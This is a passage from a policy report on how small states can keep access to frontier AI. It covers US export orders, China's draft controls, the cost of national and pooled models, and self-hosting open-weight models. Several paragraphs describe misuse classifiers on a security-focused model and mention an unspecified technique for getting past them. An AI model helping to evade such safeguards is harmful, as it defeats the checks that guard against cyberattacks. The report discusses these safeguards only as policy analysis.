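| How it ended | Rescinded in May 2025, before the main duties began | Lifted after 18 days |

For an ordinary ministry, the framework would have been much less disruptive. It limited where developers could send their weights and how many chips a country could import, but it did not stop officials from using a model over the internet. Governments in the middle tier knew their status and had time to object, and several did. The June letter was narrower, covering only two products, but close allies had no better claim to them than anyone else.

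The framework would have been a greater obstacle to states that wanted to build their own AI. According to Caixin Global's *Detailed explanation of new US export controls on AI chips* (2025), the controls covered the weights of closed models trained on American chips anywhere in the world. A national developer using Nvidia hardware could therefore have needed American permission to sell its model abroad. Open-weight models were exempt.

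The Trump administration dropped the framework, saying it had "stifled American innovation", and with it the legal category the framework had created for model weights. The Harvard essay suggests that the loss of this category is partly why Commerce had to stretch other powers in June 2026. A state that had welcomed the end of the three tiers as a return to free trade in AI therefore had no rule from which it could tell what to expect.

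### Weaponised interdependence

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman set out a theory of how countries turn trade links into weapons, which they called weaponised interdependence. Global networks tend to run through a few hubs, and a state that controls a hub can cut others off from the network (the chokepoint effect) or watch what passes through the hub (the panopticon effect). Their examples were the messaging system banks use for payments and the infrastructure of the internet. Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to frontier AI, where the hubs are a handful of models and the clouds that serve them.

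A country that uses a chokepoint as a weapon usually wants something, and the target can end the pressure by giving way. The June order also closed a chokepoint, but none of the accounts of it mentions a demand on Britain, Canada or any other ally. The US government's dispute was with Anthropic, so foreign governments had nothing to concede, and their good relations with the United States did not protect them.

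The panopticon effect gets less attention, but it operates even when access is uninterrupted because every request goes through the developer's machines. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the filters. It has also promised to show the US government its reports on misuse before publishing them. Neither practice amounts to spying on foreign ministries, but intelligence services would be interested in a month of a security team's requests.

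Data about customers could also make a future cut-off easier to sustain. After the order, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality, HSF Kramer reports. In June the company could not separate foreigners from Americans, so the order also hurt American businesses and gave them a strong reason to press for its end. A developer that can sort its users by nationality could obey a similar order without disrupting service for Americans. Washington would then face less political pressure at home to lift the order.

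A state that controls a chokepoint is restrained by its customers' ability to leave. After the order, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that repeated coercion makes customers leave faster, as American control of satellite navigation led others to build their own systems. The restraint is strongest where good substitutes exist. It protects a team that hunts for unknown flaws much less, because open-weight models are furthest behind on that work.

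### Aberration or pattern?

Anthropic was an unusual target because it was already feuding with the government. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had labelled it a "supply chain risk". According to *Who pulls the plug*, an analysis by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, a federal judge found that the government's measures appeared designed to punish the company. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official then blamed the export order on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable. If the feud explains the June order, a state could avoid most of the risk of losing access by buying from a company on better terms with the White House.

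The technical case for the order was also weak. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code that had alarmed officials. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but it also reports that CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The government might not have acted if it had checked first. It would be reassuring if officials learned from the mistake, but the order may also show how little it takes to trigger a worldwide ban.

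The main evidence against the feud theory is OpenAI, which held GPT-5.6 back from the public at the government's request even though it was not in a comparable public fight with the administration. Axios reports that OpenAI complained that the government's reviews were not sustainable. The executive order of 2 June, which applies to the whole industry, had set up a review process before the Amazon report became a crisis. The Diffusion Framework came from a president of the other party, so administrations of both parties have claimed the power to decide which foreigners may have the strongest American AI.

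American policy since July has been looser for models than for chips. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public in September, after AISI had tested it. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published an interim rule on advanced chips. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop restricted countries from renting computing power that they are not allowed to import. Data centres anywhere now need a licence for advanced chips if they provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

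The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, none of them an American adversary, because BIS fears that chips sent there will end up in China. Companies with American headquarters can be exempt (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Singapore's government may therefore need American permission to buy advanced chips for its own data centre, while an American cloud company operating there may not. This makes it harder for these states to reduce their dependence on American clouds.

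The November rule is at least public, with named countries and stated exceptions, and BIS says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed it. In these respects, it is closer to the Diffusion Framework than to the letter of 12 June. On this evidence, American control over foreign access to AI looks permanent, while the sudden worldwide shutdown looks more like an accident of one dispute. A similar shutdown could still happen again, because the legal powers behind the first letter are unchanged and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the settlement between the company and the administration a "fragile truce".

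A small state has two risks to plan for. One is a sudden outage that lasts days or weeks and affects everybody. The other is a slow, selective loss of access, which a government may not notice at first because its subscriptions keep working while the strongest models go to others.

### Weaker versions

A producer state can keep its best AI at home without cutting off foreign access. It can let companies export a version that is worse at the tasks it worries about, much as the United States once degraded the civilian GPS signal.

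Fable shows how this could work. Small AI systems called classifiers check each request. If a request looks like dangerous security work, they block it, tell the user, and pass it to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets just past the filter still doesn't reach anything dangerous. To end the June dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks more innocent requests during routine coding and debugging.

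The model that foreign security teams got back in July was therefore slightly less useful than the one they had lost in June. Ordinary Americans get the same filters on Fable, so it is not an export version. But in the last days of June, only American institutions were approved to use the less filtered Mythos. That arrangement was temporary, but a government could easily make it a lasting policy.

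For most public services, a filtered model would be far better than none, because tax officials and translators would rarely trigger the filters. The danger is that a ministry may believe it has bought frontier access for its cyber-defence team when the team's most important questions go to last year's model. Fable notifies users when this happens, but another supplier might not, so a careful ministry would run the same set of its own security tasks every month and look for a drop in the results.

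### Models that developers hold back

Companies also exclude governments by choice. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its first Mythos model too dangerous for public release. HSF Kramer reports that at first only the US government and a few dozen security firms and large technology companies could test it. Foreign governments joined later, at Anthropic's invitation.

A government agency that is allowed to test one version of a model may not get access to the next. In September, Anthropic reportedly released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI, which had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the June launch. In the same week, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 after months of talks but had no access to Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 about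 three months after its release, a delay equal to much of the lead that closed models have over open-weight ones on cyber tasks.

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause applies equally to foreign and American customers, so a small state's firms do not fall behind American firms that buy from the same company.

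After the June dispute, Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security. American officials may be able to study and prepare for a model while it is off the market, but most other governments cannot. A long pause could also let attackers get a comparable open-weight model before many defenders have seen the original.

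When an export order blocks access, a state's diplomats have to persuade the US government, and Britain's failure suggests this is hard even for a close ally. When a developer holds a model back, the state has to show the company that the state's security agency can use the model safely and keep it from leaking. A government can prepare for that by naming one agency to handle access and vetting the staff who would use the model.

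### What China can do

The Chinese government can also interrupt the supply of Chinese models to states that rely on them. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reports that in July 2026 Chinese regulators asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign downloads of their models' weights, though foreigners could still have used the models as a service.

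On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published draft controls on 23 AI technologies, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology. It does not cover access through programming interfaces, websites and apps, or anything already public, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). China would thus control model weights but not access to hosted services, whereas the American letter of June covered both.

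The strictest parts concern data and sensitive uses. China would ban the export of large models trained on "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that China would also ban the export of core technology for agents that serve national defence, critical information systems or central government work. Few small states would expect to buy that technology. The data rules could matter more to them, because a foreign ministry cannot find out what data a developer used to train a model, and officials in Beijing would decide which data counts as important.

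China's export controls look permissive for now. The commerce ministry says that most AI technology will remain free to export and that open-source releases will get simplified licences. In October, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and gained the right to release models openly and license them abroad. Neither company had confirmed this when the report appeared.

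Registration still gives Beijing a say over open releases that it did not formally have before. Until October, a Chinese developer could publish its weights when it was ready. Exporters now have to register certain transfers first, even though the catalogue is still a draft, so a ministry can delay DeepSeek's next model instead of approving it. Beijing might do so if it decided that open releases help its rivals, or if attackers used a Chinese model against Chinese targets, a possibility that Woodward and Rogoyski raise. A foreign government's downloaded copy would then fall further behind the frontier with each release that China held back.

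## Can a small state build its own model, alone or with others?

No foreign official can withdraw a model that a state has trained and runs on its own machines. That protection looks more valuable now that the United States has cut off its allies once and China is drafting its own controls. The cost of such a model depends mostly on how good it has to be and for how long.

### What a frontier model costs

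Stories about cheap AI models usually quote the cost of the final training run, which is a small part of what a developer spends. Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train (quoted in Willison, 2025). Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on computing for research and training and $2.7 billion on computing to answer customers' requests, with about $2.9 billion left for staff and everything else. Training a model like Sonnet 3.7 would account for roughly one percent of the $4.1 billion.

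*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) explains where developers spend much of the money that doesn't go to the final training run. They run large numbers of experiments, many of which fail but show them how to make the final run work. They use their own coding agents, which now do much of the work inside a frontier company. They also spend money on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success. A state that budgets only for the final run leaves out these costs.

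The cost of building a leading model grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Better methods don't lower this cost, because developers spend the savings on a stronger model. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* points out that even a profitable developer has reason to put every dollar into the next training run, because it would otherwise lose its lead. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years.

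Meanwhile, the cost of matching any particular model falls because chips improve, researchers take methods with them to new employers, and followers already know which approach works. Suppose, for illustration, that a frontier training run costs $100 million this year, that this cost multiplies by 2.5 each year, and that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls by two-thirds each year.

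| Aim | This year | Next year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the best model of the day | $100 million | $250 million | $625 million |
| Match this year's best model | $100 million | $33 million | $11 million |
| Stay exactly one year behind the best | $13 million | $33 million | $83 million |

A state can build a single model cheaply if it waits two years. Staying a year behind the leader costs 7.5 times less than leading, but those costs grow just as fast as the leader's. Leicht raised this problem in an earlier essay, *Import Imperatives*, arguing that a follower's costs rise with the frontier while most of the revenue goes to the leading companies.

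### Anthropic's disclosure

Outsiders had overestimated how much computing went into training some of the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The Diffusion Framework of 2025 would have controlled closed models only above that threshold, so it would not have covered most of the 2026 Claude models.

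An Nvidia H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At this rate, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours, or roughly $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. The 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and many of the models needed considerably less. Many governments could find $140 million, so the argument that small states cannot afford a strong model has to rest on something other than the price of the final run.

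Kaplan's statement covers most of the models but not all. A commenter on backslashN's post notes that Mythos and Fable, which foreign governments lost access to in June, could have used more computing. Anthropic also needed less computing because it has better methods, which it keeps secret. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Without those methods, a state that rented the same 69 million chip-hours would probably get a worse model.

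Kaplan's figures also suggest how much those methods matter. After the first stage of training, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text. But they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*), and most of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

The disclosure therefore makes chips less of an obstacle and hiring researchers more of one. Leicht would offer senior researchers $5–8 million a year each to leave American companies, and calls this a "somewhat legal" form of industrial espionage because the researchers bring their former employers' techniques with them. Hiring fifty would cost $250–400 million a year, about two or three times the price of the training run. Leicht also expects this approach to work less well as developers keep their teams apart and rely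 more on AI agents, which rivals can't hire away.

### What national programmes have produced

National models have used far less computing than 10²⁶ operations. Engineers estimate the operations in a training run by multiplying the number of weights in a model by the number of text fragments it reads, and then by six. This method gives very similar totals for two well-known national models, and an estimate based on chip-hours gives a very similar total for South Korea's A.X K1.

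| Model | Developer | Weights | Estimated operations | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | 180 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 4% |
| Apertus | Swiss public universities and supercomputing centre | 70 billion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 6% |
| A.X K1 | Consortium led by SK Telecom | 519 billion | 2.6–3.9 × 10²⁴ | 3–4% |

At $2 per chip-hour, the main phase of training A.X K1 would have cost around $5 million. Many states can afford these sums, but their models fall behind when spending doesn't keep up. The United Arab Emirates' Falcon 180B topped a widely used ranking of open models when it came out in September 2023. Three years later, no model from the country was in Arena's top fifteen.

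Apertus had a different aim. Chatham House describes it as a fully open model designed to be audited, to work in many languages, and to avoid reliance on foreign companies. An auditor can inspect how the Swiss built it, which is impossible with a closed model. For Ticino's confidential translations, being able to inspect the model mattered more than its ranking.

In 2023, Singapore's government launched a S$70 million (about US$52 million) programme to make language models for Southeast Asia. Its engineers also began by training small models from scratch for the SEA-LION family. Later versions adapt foreign open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, to the region's languages. Singapore has more AI expertise than almost any other small state, so its choice should make governments wary of training a model from scratch if they want it mainly for its command of their language.

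South Korea has gone furthest towards building a competitive national model. It announced $75 billion of investment in sovereign AI in June 2025, according to Chatham House, though that covers far more than models. Its government supports several consortia, compares their models and drops the weaker teams. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites a Korean ministry's count that Epoch AI's list of notable models included eight Korean models in 2025, against 59 American and 35 Chinese, and four more Korean ones in the first half of 2026. That is impressive for a country of South Korea's size. However, the list does not rank models, and Brookings accepts that the Korean ones are not as good as the best.

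A competition also spreads chips across several teams, at least at first. The ATOM Project, an American campaign for open models, estimates that even to lead only in open models, a developer needs several clusters of more than 10,000 H100-class chips. It warns that many small projects together cannot match a large one. SK Telecom's consortium, by comparison, used at most 1,536 chips.

The European Union has started with computing hardware. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories", more than the four or five in its earlier plans. Brookings puts the public funding at up to €10 billion, about half of it from the EU, and says the Commission hopes to attract €20 billion or more in private money. The first sites should open around mid-2028, when the chips in the original plan will be several years old. The programme still doesn't specify who will train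 a model at these sites.

The CNAS index shows that American companies are involved in much of this, chiefly through Nvidia's chips and Meta's Llama models. Japan's Noetra, a consortium with 44 investors that is building models for robots, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Mulani (2026), in *Visions of Sovereign AI*, calls such arrangements "vendor-chaperoned sovereignty", because the supplier offers a country AI on terms that tie it to the supplier's products. A state that has trained a national model this way can keep using it if the supplier cuts off access, but it needs new chips to train a successor.

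### Should a state support a national champion?

Leicht's early objection to national AI companies was that they fail too slowly. A government that has ignored AI may change course after a shock, but one that has put a few hundred million into a local developer will hear that everything is going well. Ministers who would be embarrassed to write off the money can easily wait another year, and by the time they give up, they may have missed the chance to negotiate good terms with a foreign supplier.

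A national champion also needs customers, and its government is tempted to provide them by taxing or regulating foreign products or by making officials buy the local one. Leicht gives the example of French civil servants who struggle to log in to an official video-call system and end up telephoning each other. The harm would be greater if a government made its exporters use weak AI while their foreign competitors had strong AI.

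Both problems come from protecting the company. Leicht accepts limited public support on equal terms, as long as nobody expects the company to reach the frontier. Such a company could still provide several benefits that a state cannot simply import, though the evidence for them varies.

Language is the most common reason for building a national model, but one of the weaker ones. Indonesia's Sahabat-AI, Spain's Alia and Sweden's GPT-SW3 all serve languages that foreign developers may neglect. But SEA-LION's later versions suggest that a state can get most of the same language benefits by adapting another developer's model, at a fraction of the cost.

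Developing skills is a better reason for a state to build its own model. Chatham House argues that working on selected parts of frontier AI helps a country understand what new models can do and what risks they bring. Engineers who have trained a model, even a mediocre one, are better able to notice when a supplier has quietly switched to a weaker model, or to run a fallback in an emergency. A state could train some of the same people by adapting open-weight models or setting up a testing institute, so the need for skills supports a small programme more than a large one.

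Features and Targets' *Against Comparative Advantage* compares middle powers today with Japan when American steam warships arrived, and notes that President Park, who led South Korea's industrialisation, took Japan's response as a model. Countries that only do what they are already good at may never learn to do anything harder. The comparison is weaker on speed, because a late entrant to steelmaking could buy a modern plant and stay competitive for years, while a model that matches the frontier may fall behind within months.

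A national champion can also improve a state's bargaining position. Leicht grants that companies behind the frontier slightly weaken American developers' hold over their customers, and that a local company can train models on data too sensitive to send abroad. The effect on prices must be modest as long as Chinese open-weight models are even cheaper.

Even Leicht partly accepts the fallback argument. *Import Imperatives* suggests that European allies might jointly keep a company like France's Mistral going in case they lose access to American models. Sharing one company would spread the cost and give it more customers. Each government would then need a guaranteed right to use the model in an emergency, which a small state can buy for less than a company of its own. But Brookings notes that Mistral itself depends increasingly on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft's money and customers, so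 the allies would have to check that their fallback could survive the same emergency.

### Training together

Pooling makes most sense for training. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a proposal on the OECD's AI website that does not represent the organisation's view, compares training a model to writing a book and inference, or running the model, to printing copies. Training costs the same however many countries use the model, so ten countries can split the bill and each run the finished model on its own machines. A small state would get a model it could not have afforded alone, and no partner could take its copy back.

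The proposal relies on resources that already exist. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes Europeans and Canadians who now work for American companies and would have to come home. The proposal also assumed that five European gigafactories would be ready by 2027, but they have already been delayed.

Federated learning could ease one worry about sharing. Each centre trains on its own data and sends out only changes to the shared model, so the data never leaves the country. France's supercomputing agency and the University of Bristol are working on this. The method suits hospital records or factory data. Training a frontier model across countries is harder, because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly and slow links between countries leave them idle.

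### The $500 billion estimate

In June 2026, in the days after Anthropic's models went offline, Leicht estimated that a full attempt to build a frontier model would cost about $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to households, industries and host regions to keep political support | $80 billion |
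| Staff | $65 billion |
| Rented computing until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Buying the useful parts of companies such as Mistral and Cohere | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

Leicht admits that the numbers could be very wrong and claims only that they are the right order of magnitude. Anthropic's December disclosure doesn't reduce them much, because Leicht based the largest item on the data centres one American developer already plans, not on the size of any single training run. By comparison, OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and the chips Leicht would buy are each considerably faster than an H100.

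The timetable may be more optimistic than the budget. Leicht thinks the project might deploy a frontier model within about two years of its launch, but he told the podcast 80,000 Hours that a big data centre realistically takes 18 to 24 months to build. For most of that time, the researchers would depend on government supercomputers and whatever chips they could rent. Reed (2026) reports that in the same interview Leicht expected every six months of delay to add about $100 billion to the cost.

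*Import Imperatives* called it a core mistake for middle powers to build their own frontier models, and in February Leicht and Ball were urging them to compete at adopting American ones. By June Leicht was calling a joint frontier project the only real protection if the best models bring decisive power and the United States cannot be relied on to share them. Leicht's view of how hard it would be to build a frontier model had barely changed, but Leicht had less confidence in the American government after it cut off allies, apparently without thinking about them.

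Leicht also did not recommend the project outright. *The Moonshot* still describes deals with American suppliers as the best available course and predicts that cabinets will refuse to fund the project. It argues mainly against half-measures. If the United States restricts access to frontier models, a weaker model would not make up for the loss, and if it doesn't, countries may as well import.

The June cut-off, when American models were unavailable for eighteen days, fits neither case. A model six months behind would have been a great help to a tax office or a hospital then, and Leicht's own earlier idea of a joint fallback was designed for such an emergency. The all-or-nothing argument holds for work where an opponent may have the best model, such as searching critical systems for unknown flaws, but most government work doesn't involve such an opponent.

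### Sharing only some layers

Brookings proposes a more selective plan, which it calls modular sovereignty. Countries would share what needs scale, including large training runs, computing, testing and some datasets, and keep control of their own applications. They would concentrate on AI for factories, robots and infrastructure, where American companies are less dominant and Europe, Japan and South Korea have decades of industrial data. China is already strong there and had 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. The countries would therefore avoid competing on price and target hospitals, power grids and railways, whose operators may refuse a Chinese controller at any price.

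The plan would also cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, but it is less risky than Leicht's project. If the shared model disappoints, the members can still use their data centres, robots and industrial software with someone else's model. Leicht's project would leave its members with much less if it narrowly failed. However, a model for running a railway would be of little use to a cyber-defence team that has lost access to Mythos.

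### Who would pay?

Leicht's $500 billion comes to $125 billion a year, or about 0.7 percent of the EU's annual output if the EU paid alone. At the same rate, a member with a $100 billion economy would owe roughly $730 million a year. That is several times what Woodward and Rogoyski think a state needs to run capable models for its government and critical infrastructure. By spending the money this way, the member would get a chance at a frontier model but give up the near-certainty of a lesser one.

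Finance ministries would refuse, according to Reed's interview, because they would be borrowing for a speculative venture that has no clear customers and would send much of its budget to American chipmakers. Leicht responds that taxpayers would own the resulting company, much as European governments once backed the aircraft maker Airbus, and could later sell part of it.

Brookings suggests raising money through European borrowing and, above all, public purchasing. EU authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. One percent of that would be €20 billion, twice the public money in the gigafactory tender, and would not need a new tax. Changes to the EU's budget and revenues, by contrast, require every member's consent. But Leicht fears that guaranteed customers remove the pressure to make a good product. That risk is smaller if governments guarantee purchases only where foreign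 control is itself unacceptable, and let all other buyers choose what works.

### Who would govern it?

Airbus was a company with a balance sheet and binding orders from customers. Gaia-X, a European attempt at a shared cloud, had a standards association and little money, and Brookings says it failed because nobody was responsible for delivering a product. Leicht would therefore give a few respected researchers control of a company run like a private business. Each government would appoint a senior "czar" to deal with the company, and members who left early would lose what they had put in.

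Small states would have little say under this design. Leicht would let countries outside the core alliance buy guaranteed access at a tier below full members, without full voting rights. Brookings would give rights in proportion to contributions, which can include energy, data or purchases as well as cash, and would require a supermajority for major spending. The Brookings proposal is better for a country like Norway, which has electricity to offer but few AI researchers. A state with nothing scarce to contribute would do well to ask for its own copy of the weights instead of a vote. Larger members might resist, because each extra copy increases the risk that spies steal the weights.

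### How might the United States respond?

The United States could stop a joint project early by refusing to license the chips. The November rule on advanced chips already requires licences for several friendly countries. Leicht hopes that Nvidia, which wants a wider range of customers, would lobby for the project. But he doubts that officials who feared Fable would let allies build an equivalent. American developers could also withhold their coding agents. Anthropic has already limited the use of its most advanced models to develop rival ones.

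Pressure could also come through tariffs or intelligence sharing, probably on one member at a time. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, given how much they depend on American security guarantees. Leicht also thinks Washington could tempt a wavering member with data centres and exemptions from export controls.

Even a project that aimed only for second place might provoke this reaction. In a transcript that traeai reposted, Leicht explains that if a follower released open models four months behind the leaders, American agencies would have only four months to prepare for each new danger, and American companies would have only four months to sell each new model. Chinese developers already create a similar deadline for cyber capabilities, but the US government has much more influence over its allies than over Chinese developers.

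A draft State Department letter, which Brookings describes from an August Reuters report, gives some idea of the American attitude. It would tell countries that members of Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains, cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The immediate target was a Chinese organisation, and the department may never have sent the letter, but the wording is broad enough to cover a joint European and Asian model.

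Leicht and Brookings disagree about what the partners should do in return. Leicht wants them to threaten to withhold the chipmaking machines and materials that American companies need. Brookings thinks an open threat would start the confrontation they want to avoid, and would rather they stockpile chips and spread purchases among suppliers. Dutch experience favours caution. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, but guywj observes in *The Future's Not Set* that this gave the country almost no influence over American export controls, because the United States could apply pressure in so many other areas.

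guywj's own proposal is to form the alliance first and use its members' combined strengths to bargain for access to American models. If it held together, its members might never need the $500 billion project, and if they did, they would already have the institutions to run it. If it fell apart at the first American offer to one of its members, they would have found that out before paying for three million chips.

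## Are open-weight models a reliable fallback?

A state whose allies drop out of a joint project can still download a model someone else has trained. This is the cheapest way to get a fallback, a less capable model that the state can run under its own control if it loses its main supply. Most of the strongest candidates are Chinese. Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI in Beijing, illustrates what a government needs before it can rely on such a model.

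### A file and the means to run it

A model's weights are a file. Kimi K3's is 1.56 terabytes, according to the newsletter Interconnected, so it fits on one ordinary hard disk. A ministry that has the file can run the model without contacting its developer, Moonshot AI, and Moonshot cannot switch the copy off. Even Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in favour of such models, says that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". Moonshot's licence has no end date and lets a government use the model internally free of charge. It also excludes every warranty, so a ministry that finds a fault has no claim on anyone.

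An open-weight model doesn't improve after a government downloads it. Kimi K3 won't have the text of next spring's tax law unless a ministry's own software finds it and sends it with the question. Engineers also have to maintain the programs that run the model. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* lists three that Moonshot recommends, and an update to any of them can break a working system.

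The largest expense is chips. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, the model has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only 104 billion of them for each token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. Most of the weights belong to 896 groups called experts, and the model picks 16 of these for each token. This keeps the calculation fairly small, but all the weights have to stay in the chips' memory because the next token may need different experts.

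One server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has just over two terabytes of this memory, enough to hold the model and serve a small team. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends at least 64 chips with very fast links between them, a setup that can serve many people more efficiently. The chips need not be Nvidia's newest. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that Moonshot tested the model on the older H200 and on other makers' chips.

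### What one installation costs

The prices below are round assumptions for a 64-chip installation, not quotations from a supplier.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | $75,000 per chip, including its share of servers, network and spares: $4.8 million, spread over four years | $1.2 million |
| Power | 150 kilowatts including cooling, at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour | $0.2 million |
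| Space, maintenance and support | 10 percent of the purchase price | $0.5 million |
| Staff | Ten engineers at $150,000 each | $1.5 million |
| Total | | $3.4 million |

The number of officials the installation can serve depends mostly on its speed. Suppose each chip produces 250 tokens a second across all its users, for a total of 16,000. Kimi K3 always reasons before it answers, so suppose each request takes 4,000 tokens, most of which the official never reads. The installation can handle four requests a second, or 14,400 an hour. If each official sends 20 requests a day, three of them in the busiest hour, it can serve 4,800 officials at about $700 per official per year.

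The speed is the least certain of these assumptions. The installation would serve 1,600 officials at a third of the assumed speed and 14,400 at three times that speed. Long documents would slow it down. In an emergency, the engineers could set the model to reason for less time, which would let more people use it but give them worse answers on hard problems. AI agents use much more capacity than people who only ask questions. If each agent produced 50 tokens a second without stopping, 320 of them would occupy the whole installation, so one busy security team could leave everybody else waiting.

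Moonshot's online service charges $15 per million tokens of output. At that price, serving the same 4,800 officials would cost about $1.3 million over 220 working days, plus a charge for the text they send in. The state would therefore pay up to $2 million a year more to keep the model under its own control. A second site, in case of a fire or a long power cut, would add $1.9 million a year if the same engineers ran both.

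Equipment for 50,000 officials would cost about $50 million on these assumptions, which fits Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate of tens to low hundreds of millions for a whole government and its critical infrastructure. But Leicht warns that a country running its entire economy on "wartime infrastructure" would be broke by the time it needed the fallback. A fallback makes more sense for a few services that cannot stop.

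The state also has to buy the chips before an emergency. Singapore, Malaysia and the other countries that need American licences under the November chip rule can't count on quick delivery during a dispute.

### Three ways to run the same model

A government can use Kimi K3 through Moonshot's service abroad, through a foreign cloud company's local data centre, or on its own machines. The answers may be identical in all three cases, but who can interrupt the service depends on which option the government chooses.

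| Where the model runs | Who sees the requests | Who can stop the service |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's online service | Moonshot | Moonshot or the Chinese government |
| An American cloud company's local data centre | The ministry, and potentially the cloud company | The cloud company, Moonshot or the American government |
| The state's own machines | The ministry | Nobody abroad, for as long as the equipment lasts |

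Moonshot's own service could be at capacity when the state needs it. Interconnected reports that the company had to pause new sign-ups after Kimi K3's launch because it was short of computing power. If American models became unavailable again, as they did in June, thousands of other customers would look for a replacement on the same day.

A ministry in Lisbon could lose access to a Chinese open-weight model running in a Portuguese data centre if America imposed sanctions on the model's developer in Beijing. Moonshot's licence, for example, requires any company that sells access to its model to sign a separate agreement if the company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million a year, which covers almost every cloud company. Interconnected argues that these agreements give the American government something to prohibit. The government could put Moonshot on a sanctions list, or block the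 agreement as a transaction with a foreign adversary. Banning a plain download is legally harder because courts might treat it as an exempt transfer of information, as the former Biden official Peter Harrell has suggested.

Running the model on the state's own machines avoids both problems, and Woodward and Rogoyski think states that could never train a frontier model can still achieve this level of control. The licence makes internal use free, but a state-owned telecoms company that sold access to ministries might count as a business serving third parties and need Moonshot's agreement. A government should settle this with its lawyers before it builds the system around such a company.

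### Dependence on Chinese developers

AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that the three most popular models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese. Meta, Nvidia and Reflection AI publish American alternatives. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests whether a model can do real jobs by typing commands into a computer, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 88.3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 56.4. Each developer tested its own model, so the exact gap is uncertain, but it is too large to come only from differences in method.

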